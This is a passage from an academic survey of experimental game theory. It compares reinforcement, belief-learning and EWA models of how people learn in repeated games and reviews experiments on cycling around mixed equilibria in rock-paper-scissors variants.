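Mookherjee and Sopher began with the more basic question of whether people respond to the payoffs they have received or to beliefs about their opponents. In 1993, they ran an experiment at the Delhi School of Economics using two versions of Rapoport and Boebel's five-action game. One added a dominated sixth action. The other kept the dominated action but merged three of the original five into one, leaving four. In the four-action version, the equilibrium probabilities are 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, with zero for the dominated action. A win paid 5 rupees in some sessions and 10 in others, which made four games in all.

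Ten fixed pairs of master's students played each game for 40 rounds. They earned about 150 rupees on average, a quarter of the monthly cost of a room and meals in a student dormitory. The money gave them a reason to think, and they had three to five minutes between rounds to do so, with a written record of past play in front of them.

Play still departed from equilibrium. In the four-action game with low stakes, for example, row players chose their third action 44 per cent of the time instead of 37.5, and their second 20.5 per cent instead of 25. The running averages generally did not move toward equilibrium, except that players gradually gave up the dominated action. Forty rounds may have been too few for further convergence.

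Mookherjee and Sopher then tried to predict each choice from one of two scores. The first was the average payoff the player had received from an action so far. The second was the payoff the action would earn on average against the opponent's past choice frequencies, as in fictitious play. They compared the scores separately for row and column players in each of four games, and the received-payoff score fit better in six of the eight groups. In seven groups, the estimates for the fictitious-play score implausibly implied that players would choose at least one action less often if its expected payoff rose, which the estimates for the received-payoff score never did.

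The dominated action provided a separate test, since players who best respond to their beliefs about what others will do should never choose it. Players mostly tried it in the early rounds and then dropped it, as they would if they were learning from its results. They also chose it more often when the stakes were higher, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

This evidence for reinforcement has some weaknesses. Expected payoffs varied much less during a session than received payoffs did, so their effect was harder to detect. An action that a player had never tried was scored as if its payoff had been zero, so the received-payoff score partly recorded which actions the player was already using. The estimated parameters also changed considerably from game to game and between early and late rounds, so the equations might have predicted a new session badly.

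### Predicting one experiment from the others

Erev and Roth (1998) tested prediction directly in *Predicting How People Play Games*. They collected every experiment they could find in which people had played a game with a single, mixed equilibrium for at least 100 rounds, and added a new one. The 12 games included O'Neill's card game, two versions of Rapoport and Boebel's game, Ochs's three games, and five that followed designs the psychologists Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson had published in 1960.

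The simplest of their learning rules gives each action i a propensity qᵢ and makes the player choose it with probability qᵢ/Σⱼqⱼ. If the player chooses action i and receives V, then

new qᵢ = qᵢ + V − Vₘᵢₙ,

where Vₘᵢₙ is the lowest payoff possible in the game. The other propensities stay the same. All actions start with equal propensities, and the size of these is the only parameter. If two actions start at 10 each and the first earns 2 more than the minimum, the player chooses it next time with probability 12/22, or 55 per cent. If they start at 100 each, the same payoff raises the probability to only 50.5 per cent.

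To predict play in one of the 12 games, Erev and Roth estimated the parameter from the other 11 and then simulated that game. They divided the rounds into blocks, compared the predicted and observed share of choices in each block, and averaged the squared differences. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in a paper also called *Predicting How People Play Games*, report an average error of 0.0357 for equilibrium and 0.0102 for the one-parameter rule. The square roots of these errors give typical misses of about 19 and 10 percentage points.

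The large margin depends heavily on which games are in the average. The following errors, multiplied by 100, are for rules whose parameters Erev and Roth fitted to all 12 games together. The three-parameter rule adds forgetting and experimentation.

| Games | Equilibrium | One-parameter rule | Three-parameter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppes and Atkinson designs (five) | 7.02 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Malcolm and Lieberman (one) | 2.11 | 2.27 | 1.24 |
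| O'Neill (one) | 0.14 | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Rapoport and Boebel (two) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Ochs (three) | 1.35 | 1.58 | 1.04 |

The one-parameter rule's advantage over equilibrium comes from the five Suppes and Atkinson games. Equilibrium did better in six of the other seven, with an average error across the seven of 1.12, compared with 1.50 for the rule. None of the Suppes and Atkinson games gave players both money and full knowledge of the payoffs, which equilibrium theory normally assumes. The evidence for the three-parameter rule is stronger, since it did better than equilibrium in 10 of the 12 games, though it had been fitted to those games.

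Sarin and Vahid also compared predicted and observed choices round by round. Whether equilibrium or the one-parameter rule predicted better depended on the game. In O'Neill's game, tests at the 5 per cent level rejected the equilibrium frequencies in 9 of 105 rounds for row players and 1 for column players, and rejected the rule in 30 and 10. In Erev and Roth's new experiment, which used one of the Suppes and Atkinson designs, tests rejected equilibrium in 153 and 219 of 500 rounds, and the rule in 52 and 46.

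### Experience-weighted attraction

Erev and Roth treated reinforcement and fictitious play as competing models. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho instead combined them in the EWA model, which they set out in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1999).

Their idea depends on describing belief learning as a kind of reinforcement. Suppose that opponents in the earlier Hawk-Dove game have chosen Hawk in six of ten rounds. A player who uses fictitious play expects Hawk to earn 8 − 10 × 0.6 = 2. Hawk would also have averaged 2 if the player had chosen it in all ten rounds, earning −2 six times and 8 four times. So a belief learner behaves like someone who reinforces every action, chosen or not, by the payoff it would have given, whereas a reinforcement learner counts only the payoffs they actually received.

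EWA keeps track of two quantities. The first is N(t), the amount of experience the player has after round t:

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1.

Each round adds one unit, and ρ determines how much of the earlier experience remains. The second is the attraction of each action j:

Aⱼ(t) = {φN(t − 1)Aⱼ(t − 1) + [δ + (1 − δ)Iⱼ(t)]πⱼ(t)} / N(t).

Here πⱼ(t) is the payoff that action j gave, or would have given, against what the opponent did in round t. Iⱼ(t) is 1 if the player chose j and 0 otherwise. The square bracket is therefore 1 for the chosen action and δ for all the others, so δ is the weight on payoffs the player missed. The parameter φ determines how quickly old attractions fade. Finally, a logit rule converts attractions into choices:

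probability of j in round t + 1 = exp[λAⱼ(t)] / Σₖ exp[λAₖ(t)].

For example, suppose that a player has two actions, each with an initial attraction of 0, and that N(0) = 1, φ = ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The player chooses the first action and receives 2, but would have received 4 from the second. Experience becomes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. The first action's attraction becomes 2/1.9, and the second's becomes 4δ/1.9.

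| Weight on missed payoffs, δ | Attraction of the chosen action | Attraction of the other action | Chance of repeating the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.11 | 26% |

The same experience makes one player more likely to repeat a choice and another more likely to change it. The model is a form of reinforcement learning when δ = 0 and weighted fictitious play when δ = 1 and φ = ρ.

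Whether attractions accumulate or remain averages depends on φ and ρ. If an action yields 2 in every round and φ is 0.9, its attraction approaches 2 when ρ is also 0.9, but approaches 20 when ρ is 0 and N(0) is 1. The logit rule depends on differences between attractions, which can grow larger when attractions accumulate, so players can end up choosing one action almost every time.

Camerer and Ho estimated EWA on part of each of three data sets and used it to predict the rest. The weight δ was generally about 0.5, so missed payoffs mattered about half as much as received ones. φ was between about 0.8 and 1, and ρ ranged from 0 to φ. Tests generally rejected both special cases, reinforcement and belief learning, in favour of EWA, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games. According to the 1997 working-paper version, reinforcement often fit the estimation data better than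 belief learning but predicted the rest less well.

### Can the data tell the models apart?

These comparisons assume that researchers who estimate several models can recognise the correct one. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested this assumption by simulating players with known learning rules and analysing their choices with four methods that economists used on human subjects. The correct rule was difficult to identify with any of the four.

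This should not be surprising, given Hopkins's finding that reinforcement and noisy fictitious play move in nearly the same way on average. Sarin and Vahid provide an example from human data. Their model has no deliberate randomness. Players estimate each action's payoff, always choose the action with the highest estimate, and then move that estimate slightly towards the payoff they receive. The model predicted Erev and Roth's 12 games with an average error of 0.0101, compared with 0.0102 for the one-parameter rule, in which every choice is random.

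Which model predicts best can also depend on how researchers measure success. *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games* (Feltovich, 2000) compared the two kinds of learning model in games where one player has information the other lacks. Both models predicted cycling around the Nash equilibrium. Both also did better than equilibrium on nearly every measure, but which of the two did better depended on the measure.

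One response is to collect data other than choices. Salmon did this in a later experiment (*Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*) and found signs that people change their decision rule as they gain experience. If so, a model with fixed parameters is wrong whichever rule it uses. This might also explain why Mookherjee and Sopher's estimates changed between the early and late rounds.

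Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2006 that estimating one set of parameters for everyone, as researchers often do, can strongly favour reinforcement over belief learning if players really differ. Suppose that half the players choose action A in 80 per cent of rounds, the other half choose it in 20 per cent, and nobody learns anything. Someone who has just chosen A has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the first half, so they will choose it again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, even though the whole group chooses A only half the time. Researchers who fit one set of parameters to everyone will mistake this difference for an effect of the earlier choice, which is what reinforcement models predict.

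Wilcox found that the bias became much smaller when the model let parameters vary between players, even if it assumed the wrong distribution for them. Mookherjee and Sopher had checked whether players differed in their leanings towards particular actions and found no significant differences. But the check did not cover differences in memory or in how strongly players respond to payoffs, which Cheung and Friedman had found.

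Another disadvantage of belief models is that researchers usually have to guess what players believe. In *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter asked players to state their beliefs. Their subjects played a two-action constant-sum game for 60 rounds, against either a fixed or a changing opponent, and before each choice they stated how likely the opponent was to choose each action. A quadratic scoring rule rewarded accuracy, with a penalty that grew with the square of the error. Under this rule, people who want to maximise their average earnings do best by stating what they believe.

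A model that used these stated beliefs explained choices far better than reinforcement or EWA. In the version published in 2002, Nyarko and Schotter also found that stated beliefs differed greatly from those fictitious play would assign to the same players. Players in earlier studies may therefore have had beliefs, and belief learning may have done badly because economists had the wrong theory of how those beliefs form.

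The result shows that players' expectations contain information about their next move that standard learning models miss. It does not make stated beliefs a better way to predict a new experiment, because using them requires fresh answers from every player in every round, while EWA needs only the payoffs and past choices. Asking players about their opponents may also make them think about those opponents more than they otherwise would.

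Jason Shachat and Todd Swarthout tested the models by having people play two games with mixed equilibria against computers that followed either Erev and Roth's reinforcement rule or EWA. A model that describes human learning accurately should play as a person would in the same position. The computers responded more than people did to chances to exploit an opponent, but too weakly to earn more from it. People played much the same way whatever kind of opponent they had. A model can thus come close to people's average choices without reacting to an opponent as people do.

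### Removing the free parameters

Critics also often complained that EWA fits well simply because it has so many parameters. In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007), Ho, Camerer and Chong responded with a version that has only one parameter, the responsiveness λ. They fixed some of the other parameters and replaced the rest with functions of the player's own experience.

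The weight on missed payoffs becomes 1 for any action that would have paid at least as much as the chosen one, and 0 for any other. Players therefore notice what they could have gained by switching and ignore what they avoided losing. The memory parameter, φ, falls when the opponent's recent choices are surprising given their whole history. It equals 1 minus half the sum of the squared differences between the recent and whole-history frequencies of each choice.

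Suppose an opponent has chosen A nine times and then switches to B, and that only the latest round counts as recent. The frequencies of A and B are 0.9 and 0.1 over the whole history, and 0 and 1 in the latest round. The squared differences add up to 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. φ is 1 minus half that sum, or 0.19, so the player discards most of what they had learned. If the opponent had continued with A, φ would be 1 and the player would forget nothing. Because φ depends on the opponent's recent play, the learning rule can change during a session, as Salmon's later experiment suggested it should.

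An earlier version was called functional EWA. In *Functional EWA*, Camerer, Ho and Chong tested it on seven games and then on three more. Either it or the original EWA generally predicted best outside the estimation sample, though one kind of reinforcement learning did well in games with mixed equilibria. Belief learning was the worst of the learning models but still predicted better than quantal response equilibrium. The comparison reduces the worry about flexibility, since a model with one parameter has little room to fit noise. But the people who designed the functions that replaced EWA's parameters already knew how EWA behaved on many data sets.

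### Drawing games at random

An earlier argument over learning and equilibrium began in the 1950s and early 1960s, when psychologists rejected equilibrium in simple games and proposed learning models instead. Larger and more varied data sets then led researchers to reject those models too, and interest faded. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, thought both rounds of the argument had the same two faults. Researchers asked whether a theory was exactly true, when none was, and they tested it on games they had chosen themselves. In the 1998 collection, equilibrium predicted much worse in some experimenters' games than in others'.

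Erev and colleagues therefore chose the games at random. Each game had two players with two actions each. For each of the four cells, a computer drew player 1's probability of winning 4 cents, with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. Player 2 won whenever player 1 did not. The researchers kept only games whose sole equilibrium was mixed. Fixed pairs then played one game each for 500 rounds. The players knew the probabilities and saw their opponent's choice after every round.

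Thirty of the games had one pair each and served to estimate the learning models. The other ten had nine pairs each, from Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh, and served to test the predictions. In one of these ten, player 1's chances of winning were:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 63% | 8% |
| Player 1 chooses B | 1% | 17% |

At equilibrium, player 1 chooses A about 23 per cent of the time and player 2 about 13 per cent. In practice, they chose it an average of 58 and 22 per cent of the time. Because player 2 chose A too often, A was the better action for player 1, who would win 20 per cent of rounds with it and 13 per cent with B. A was the worse action for player 2, but it still won often enough to keep being rewarded. Even in the last 100 rounds, player 2 chose A 22 per cent of the time.

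To judge whether a false theory is close enough to be useful, Erev and colleagues compared it with a simple alternative, which is to watch other people play the same game and predict that the next player will do what they did on average. Let S² be the variance between players in the same position. The average of m players then predicts another player with an expected squared error of S² + S²/m. The first term arises because the new player differs from the true average, and the second because m players give only an estimate of it. If a theory has a mean squared error of M, it does equally well when

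m = S²/(M − S²).

They called this the theory's equivalent number of observations. A value of 10 means that the theory predicts a new player's behavior as accurately as the average behavior of ten earlier players does.

| Model | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
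| Normalised fictitious play | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| EWA | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.4 |

In the normalised version of fictitious play, players respond less strongly to payoffs when payoffs vary more. Its value of 107 is not very precise, because M and S² were almost equal, so a tiny change in either would alter the ratio greatly.

The gap between equilibrium and the learning models is much more reliable. Subtracting S² from M leaves the squared distance between a prediction and the average player. Over all 500 rounds, equilibrium typically missed that average by about 18 percentage points and reinforcement learning by about 4. Equilibrium predictions became more accurate as players gained experience, but even in the last 100 rounds, observing two pairs of players gave a better prediction. Unlike the 1998 result, this one can't be attributed to an experimenter's choice of games.

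The differences among the learning models were small. EWA, with five parameters, fitted the 30 estimation games best but predicted the ten new ones slightly worse than most of the simpler models. Its weight on missed payoffs, δ, was also hard to estimate, since a version with δ = 0.3 had a prediction error of 0.0284 and a restricted version with δ = 0.9 had one of 0.0301. Erev and colleagues noted that the models differ more clearly when players get limited feedback or face rare outcomes, so these games were poorly suited to choosing between them.

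The computer could select only constant-sum games with two actions, and the same pair played together throughout, so the results may not apply to other kinds of game. Equilibrium might predict play better in games with a dominant action, where Friedman's groups had settled quickly. The predictions also concerned how often people chose each action, so a model could predict those frequencies well without capturing the order of the choices.

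### Newer models and larger games

EWA has to update an attraction for every action, which is awkward when players can choose any number between 0 and 100. *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games* (Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko, 2024) tests a model designed for such games. In a typical beauty contest, the player whose guess is closest to half the group's average guess wins, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

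Their model, which Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard developed, gives each player a pool of 100 possible guesses. After each round, about 3 per cent of the pool changes at random. The model then draws guesses from the pool two at a time and copies whichever would have done better into a new pool, until the new pool is full. The player's next guess comes from this new pool, with better guesses more likely to be chosen. Evolution thus takes place within each player instead of across a population. The researchers used parameter values from earlier studies and estimated none for these games.

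They compared its predictions with the median guess in earlier experiments, starting every model from the guesses people had made in the first round. In contests with a single number, its typical error over the next three rounds was 7.4, almost the same as the 7.6 of a simpler rule that gives the best response to the last round. The model had the smallest error in only two of the six contests.

Its advantage was much larger when players guessed two numbers at once and each target depended on the group's averages. Over 14 rounds, its typical error was 5.2, compared with 8.0 for an adaptive rule in which players move part of the way from their last guess to the last target, and 19.7 for the best-response rule. In the researchers' earlier comparison on these games, a simple adaptive model had also predicted play better than EWA did.

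One of the two-number games shows why immediate best responses predict so badly. If the group's average for the second number is above its equilibrium value, the target is one and a half times as far below it. As in the earlier example of inertia, play moves away from equilibrium if people adjust fully, but here it converges if they cover less than 80 per cent of the distance to the last target. People covered an estimated 49 to 79 per cent of that distance in the four sessions, and the median guesses converged to the equilibrium.

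## Does play keep cycling where theory says equilibrium is unstable?

In the two-number beauty contests, people reached an equilibrium because they adjusted only part of the way towards each target. In some other games, learning theory predicts that if people respond to payoffs strongly enough, play will move away from the only equilibrium and keep cycling, however small the adjustments.

Experimenters can test this by comparing two games with the same mixed Nash equilibrium, which is stable under learning in one game and unstable in the other. Nash equilibrium predicts the same play in both. People who are bad at randomising, or who need more practice, should have the same trouble in both. A difference in play is therefore hard to explain without a theory of how people adjust.

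### Averages near equilibrium

In 2001, Fang-Fang Tang compared stable and unstable three-action games, using random matching. According to Cason and colleagues, Tang found no strong difference between them.

Engle-Warnick and Hopkins tried fixed pairing instead. Their 128 subjects, students in Montreal, played one game each for 100 rounds. In the unstable game, both players had these payoffs:

| Payoff to a player who chooses | against Left | against Centre | against Right |
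|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 108 | 324 |
| Centre | 432 | 0 | 108 |
| Right | 108 | 405 | 0 |

The best response to Left is Centre, to Centre is Right, and to Right is Left. In the stable game, one player had the same payoffs and the other had payoffs opposed to them, which made the game constant-sum apart from a change of scale. The unstable equilibrium is unstable only if people respond strongly enough to payoffs, so some pairs played for stakes almost 80 per cent higher. Judging by estimates from the stag hunts of Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, the lower stakes were close to the threshold for instability and the higher ones were above it.

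Average play was near equilibrium in all four treatments, and the running averages changed little after about 25 rounds. In the unstable game, players chose the three actions 29, 36 and 35 per cent of the time at low stakes and 31, 35 and 34 per cent at high stakes. The Nash equilibrium is 28, 33 and 39 per cent, and the TASP is 30, 34 and 36. The TASP fits a little better than the Nash equilibrium, but a simple best-response cycle, with each action played a third of the time, fits nearly as well, so averages can't distinguish between the theories in this game.

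The order of choices was more informative. In every treatment, students were more likely to choose an action when it was the best response to their opponent's last move. The two players' choices in the same round were also related.

These cycles are evidence against equilibrium, but they were also a problem for learning theory, because they were strong in the stable game too. With higher stakes, some players in the stable game cycled more, when they should have come closer to equilibrium. The relationship between partners' choices did change as the theory predicts, becoming stronger in the second half of the unstable games and weaker in the second half of the stable ones. But Engle-Warnick and Hopkins considered the differences too small to rule out a simpler account, in which the time average of play converges in every game but behaviour does not converge in any of them.

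### A fourth action called Dumb

Cason and colleagues turned to rock-paper-scissors with Dumb, the extra action that Benaïm and colleagues had analysed. Their unstable game was:

| Payoff to a player who chooses | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | against Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| Paper | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Scissors | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
| Dumb | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

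A tie between two players of Rock, Paper or Scissors paid 90 in the unstable game and 60 in the stable one, while a win paid 120 in the unstable game and 150 in the stable one. Compared with a tie, a win therefore paid 30 more and a loss 90 less in the unstable game, while a win paid 90 more and a loss 60 less in the stable one. The Nash equilibrium of both games puts one-half on Dumb and one-sixth on each other action, whereas the TASP of the unstable game puts nothing on Dumb.

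Dumb should disappear from the unstable game but not from the stable one. When Rock, Paper and Scissors are equally common, Dumb earns more than they do in both games as long as fewer than half the players choose it, so its share should rise towards one-half. But if nobody plays Dumb, 80 per cent play Rock and the rest divide equally between Paper and Scissors, then in the unstable game Paper earns 105 and Dumb only 90. Imbalances among the three ordinary actions should grow in the unstable game until there is always one that earns more than Dumb, while in the stable game they should die out.

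The experiment had 144 students, in 12 sessions of 12. They played 80 rounds with random matching, though a tornado warning cut one session to 70. Before each round, students stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action, and afterwards they saw how many people in the session had chosen each one. In half the sessions, points were worth two and a half times as much money as in the other half.

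| Percentage of choices that were Dumb | Unstable, high stakes | Unstable, low stakes | Stable, high stakes | Stable, low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| TASP | 0 | 0 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Observed | 26 | 37 | 38 | 42 |

Nash equilibrium predicts that Dumb will be the most common action in all four treatments, and equally common in each. Dumb was the most common action in three of them, but its frequency differed between treatments. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) allows Dumb any frequency from 25 to 50 per cent, and all four results are in that range. It also predicts that higher stakes will bring play closer to Nash, but in the unstable game they moved play further away. Learning theory correctly predicted this effect, and that Dumb would be rarest in the unstable game with high stakes, but its prediction that Dumb would never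 be played there was far off.

A frequency of 26 per cent is also very close to the 25 per cent expected if people chose at random among four actions. But it would be odd for people to choose more randomly when more money is at stake, so the difference between treatments is better evidence for learning theory than the 26 per cent figure.

The trend over time was less favourable to the theory. Dumb tended to become more common in all four treatments, including the one in which it should eventually have vanished. An initial rise is consistent with learning theory, since Dumb is the best response when all four actions are equally common. But the theory wrongly predicted that imbalances between the actions would later make Dumb a worse choice. From round 23 onwards, Dumb was the best response to all previous play in all six unstable sessions, usually by 2 to 8 points, so players had little reason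 to abandon it.

Players' stated beliefs give some support to the idea that cycles persist. From the first half of the session to the second, the average change in beliefs between rounds shrank by 20 to 27 per cent in three of the treatments, but by only 2 per cent in the unstable game with high stakes.

Cason and colleagues also estimated the EWA model, and the results fit poorly with the theory behind the TASP. Fictitious play gives missed payoffs the same weight as received ones, but the estimated weight on missed payoffs was zero in every treatment. When they let other parameters vary between players to avoid the bias Wilcox had found, the weight was still at most 0.11. The players seem to have repeated actions that had paid them well and ignored what other actions would have earned.

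Players also responded weakly to payoffs. Estimates of the precision λ were between 0.01 and 0.07, but the unstable equilibrium should repel play only if λ is above about 0.17. At such low values, the theory predicts that play will settle near a quantal response equilibrium in both games. So learning theory predicted how the treatments would differ, but the learning model that best fitted the choices has trouble explaining the difference.

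### Three minutes of continuous play

None of these experiments produced cycles visible in a plot of the group's behaviour. Cason and colleagues produced visible cycles in a later experiment, for which they designed new software. Eight players chose among three actions by clicking on a triangle whose corners stood for the pure actions and whose interior stood for mixtures. The experiment used mean matching, and colours on the triangle showed what each choice would currently earn against the rest of the group, so players did not have to calculate it themselves.

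The researchers compared four ways of adjusting:

| Treatment | What players could do |
|---|---|
| Continuous, slow | click at any time; their mixture moved gradually, taking 10 seconds from one corner to another |
| Continuous, instant | click at any time; their mixture changed at once |
| Discrete, mixed | choose any mixture once every 9 seconds |
| Discrete, pure | choose one action once every 9 seconds |

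Each period lasted three minutes, so a discrete period had 20 rounds. Eleven groups played 25 periods each, changing games and treatments every five periods. In the unstable game, a win earned 12 or 6 more than a tie, and a loss earned 60 or 30 less. In the stable game, a win earned 60 or 30 more than a tie, and a loss earned 12 or 6 less. Both games have a Nash equilibrium of 25 per cent Rock, 25 per cent Paper and 50 per cent Scissors. A second unstable game reversed the order of best responses, so any cycles should run in the opposite direction.

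To measure cycling, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average choice crossed it in each direction. Their cycle rotation index is

(counterclockwise crossings − clockwise crossings) / (all crossings).

The index is 1 if the group always circles counterclockwise, −1 if it always circles clockwise and about 0 if it wanders. In the stable game with instant adjustment, groups crossed the line an average of 24.1 times per period counterclockwise and 5.8 times clockwise, which gives an index of about 0.6.

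Cycles appeared in both the stable and unstable games whenever players could adjust continuously. With slow adjustment, the group's average typically circled the equilibrium about ten times in three minutes. It moved counterclockwise in the stable game and the first unstable game, and clockwise in the reversed one. Errors in randomising would not produce a cycle that changes direction with the payoffs, so the reversal is strong evidence that people were following the best responses.

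The cycles were wider in the unstable games, as theory predicts, but never as wide as the Shapley triangle. In the stable game, theory predicts that play will settle at equilibrium. The cycles in that game usually narrowed from one period to the next but did not die out. Even in the later periods, the group's shares typically stayed a straight-line distance of about 0.1 from the equilibrium shares.

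Average play was close to equilibrium throughout, but the TASP predicted it better in the unstable games. The Nash equilibrium gives Rock and Paper the same frequency in all three games. The TASP predicts more Paper than Rock in the first unstable game (31 and 24 per cent) and more Rock than Paper in the reversed one. With slow adjustment, players chose Paper 28 per cent of the time and Rock 23 per cent in the first game, and Paper 24 per cent and Rock 30 per cent in the reversed one. Players earned between 48.8 and 50.7 in the unstable games, compared with 48 at equilibrium and 51.1 over the Shapley cycle. In the stable game they earned about 48.

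### Why earlier experiments missed the cycles

The discrete treatments looked much more like the earlier experiments. They showed no clear rotation in either direction in the stable game. The unstable game produced significant rotation, but plots of the group's path were hard to recognise as cycles. The players, payoffs and coloured triangle were the same as before, so the timing of decisions must have made the difference.

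Cason and colleagues explain part of this with the size of each adjustment, s, the share of people who adjust multiplied by how far they move towards a noisy best response. If half the group moves 60 per cent of the way, s is 0.3. With large steps the group can overshoot, even in a stable game. For example, if everyone plays Rock and then switches to Paper at once, the next best response is Scissors, and the group goes round the edge of the triangle for ever, whatever a win or a loss is worth.

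In simulations of the stable game with λ = 0.2, play settled at the equilibrium only when the step size s was below 0.3. With larger steps, it stayed some distance away, though still closer than in the unstable game. This can explain why cycles persisted in the stable game and why distances from equilibrium were generally larger in treatments with larger steps. The researchers developed this explanation after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

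Large steps also make rotation harder to detect. When a group jumps straight across the triangle between two observations, nobody can tell whether it moved clockwise or counterclockwise. Random matching adds more noise.

The usual measures of convergence rely on averages, so they could not have detected cycles. In an experiment summarised by Cason and colleagues, Moshe Hoffman and colleagues had groups of eight play three versions of rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds with mean matching. Average play was close to equilibrium in all three. The typical distance from equilibrium was about what chance would produce, except in the version with the smallest reward for winning, where it was larger. That is the instability learning theory predicts, but the researchers reported no evidence of cycles.

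### Slow cycles in random pairs

Play also cycled without continuous time. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students at Zhejiang University play in groups of six, with random matching, for 300 rounds. Players saw only their own result and their opponent's choice. A tie paid 1, a loss 0 and a win between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. The equilibrium is stable when a win pays more than 2.

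The researchers measured the angle by which the group's mixture turned around the centre of the triangle in each round, and added up the angles. Turns in opposite directions cancel, so random movement gives a total near zero, while even a weak tendency to turn one way shows up in a long enough session.

| Payoff for a win | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium under learning | unstable | borderline | stable | stable | stable |
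| Net cycles per 100 rounds | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The rotation was significant at all five payoffs and slightly faster in the second half of the session, so it was not dying out. But it was very slow, at three cycles per 100 rounds. At that rate, a group would complete little more than half a cycle in one of the 20-round discrete periods and between two and three cycles in the 80 rounds of the experiment with Dumb, so noise could easily hide the rotation.

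The speed of the cycles did not depend significantly on the payoff for winning. This is weak evidence against the distinction between stable and unstable games, because the theory mainly predicts that their cycles differ in width. Cason and colleagues had also found that cycles in their stable and unstable games differed significantly in width but not in frequency.

Wang and colleagues traced the rotation to how individuals reacted to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their action. When a win paid 2 or more, losers tended to switch to whatever would have beaten their opponent. Suppose too many people in a group play Rock. Paper players mostly win and stay with Paper, while Scissors players mostly lose to Rock and switch to Paper. Paper then becomes too common, and the same reactions move the group on to Scissors.

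A model in which players react in this way, with probabilities measured from the data, produced 1.7 to 3.5 cycles per 100 rounds, close to the observed speeds. In the model, each player also chooses each action one-third of the time on average, as in equilibrium, so a test based on averages would not reject equilibrium. However, the probabilities were measured in the same sessions as the cycles, so the match shows only that individual reactions are enough to produce the cycles. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review, points out that the model is purely descriptive and that the reactions may result from some deeper learning process.

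### Can the equations predict the cycles?

If adjustment dynamics cause the cycles, they should predict how cycles differ between games. Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, tested this with data that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura collected to compare theories of average play. The data cover 864 people across 12 games similar to matching pennies. Each group had two populations of four, and in each of 200 rounds players played against a random member of the other population.

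For these games, the replicator equation predicts cycles around the equilibrium that neither grow nor shrink, as in Friedman's game between buyers and sellers. Groups went round the equilibrium in the predicted direction in all 12 games, and significantly so in 11. In 200 rounds, they made a net 1.3 circuits in the slowest game and 12 in the fastest. The average radius did not change significantly between the first and second halves in any game.

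Cycles were faster in the games where the equation predicted faster cycles. The predicted speeds were far too high, at 0.14 to 0.42 cycles per round compared with an observed range of 0.01 to 0.06, but they assume that one round equals one unit of time, which is arbitrary. A version of the equation that divides payoff advantages by the average payoff predicted 0.02 to 0.11 cycles per round, much closer to the data, and explained the differences between games slightly better.

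These predictions describe movement close to equilibrium. In *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, Wang, Chen and Wang (2016) compared 15 models with movement across the whole triangle, and the replicator equation did much worse. They measured the group's speed and rotation at each position in the instant-adjustment sessions of the continuous-time experiment. All the models without adjustable parameters correctly predicted counterclockwise rotation and slow movement near the equilibrium, so the useful comparison was how fast groups moved elsewhere.

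Groups moved faster near the edges of the triangle than near the equilibrium. Under the replicator equation rare actions spread slowly, a weakness that Cheung and Friedman's two-population data had also suggested. Of the six models without adjustable parameters, the replicator equation and best-response dynamics were among the worst, and projection dynamics was the best. In that model,

dxᵢ/dt = payoff to action i − plain average of the payoffs to all actions,

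so a rare action can spread as fast as a common one with the same advantage. This makes sense for people who can see on a screen what every action would earn. They do not need to wait until someone else has tried it.

### When the cycle is an equilibrium of another kind

A pair of players who cycle together may be failing to reach Nash equilibrium and still have no reason to regret what they do. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, studied a game in which both players earn nothing if they match. Otherwise one earns 200 and the other 100:

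| First player's payoff, second player's payoff | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |
| Middle | 200, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 200 |
| Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time, which earns them 100 on average. They would earn 150 if they spread their play evenly over the six combinations that pay something and avoided the three that pay nothing. Players who take turns playing a best response to each other pass through exactly those six combinations.

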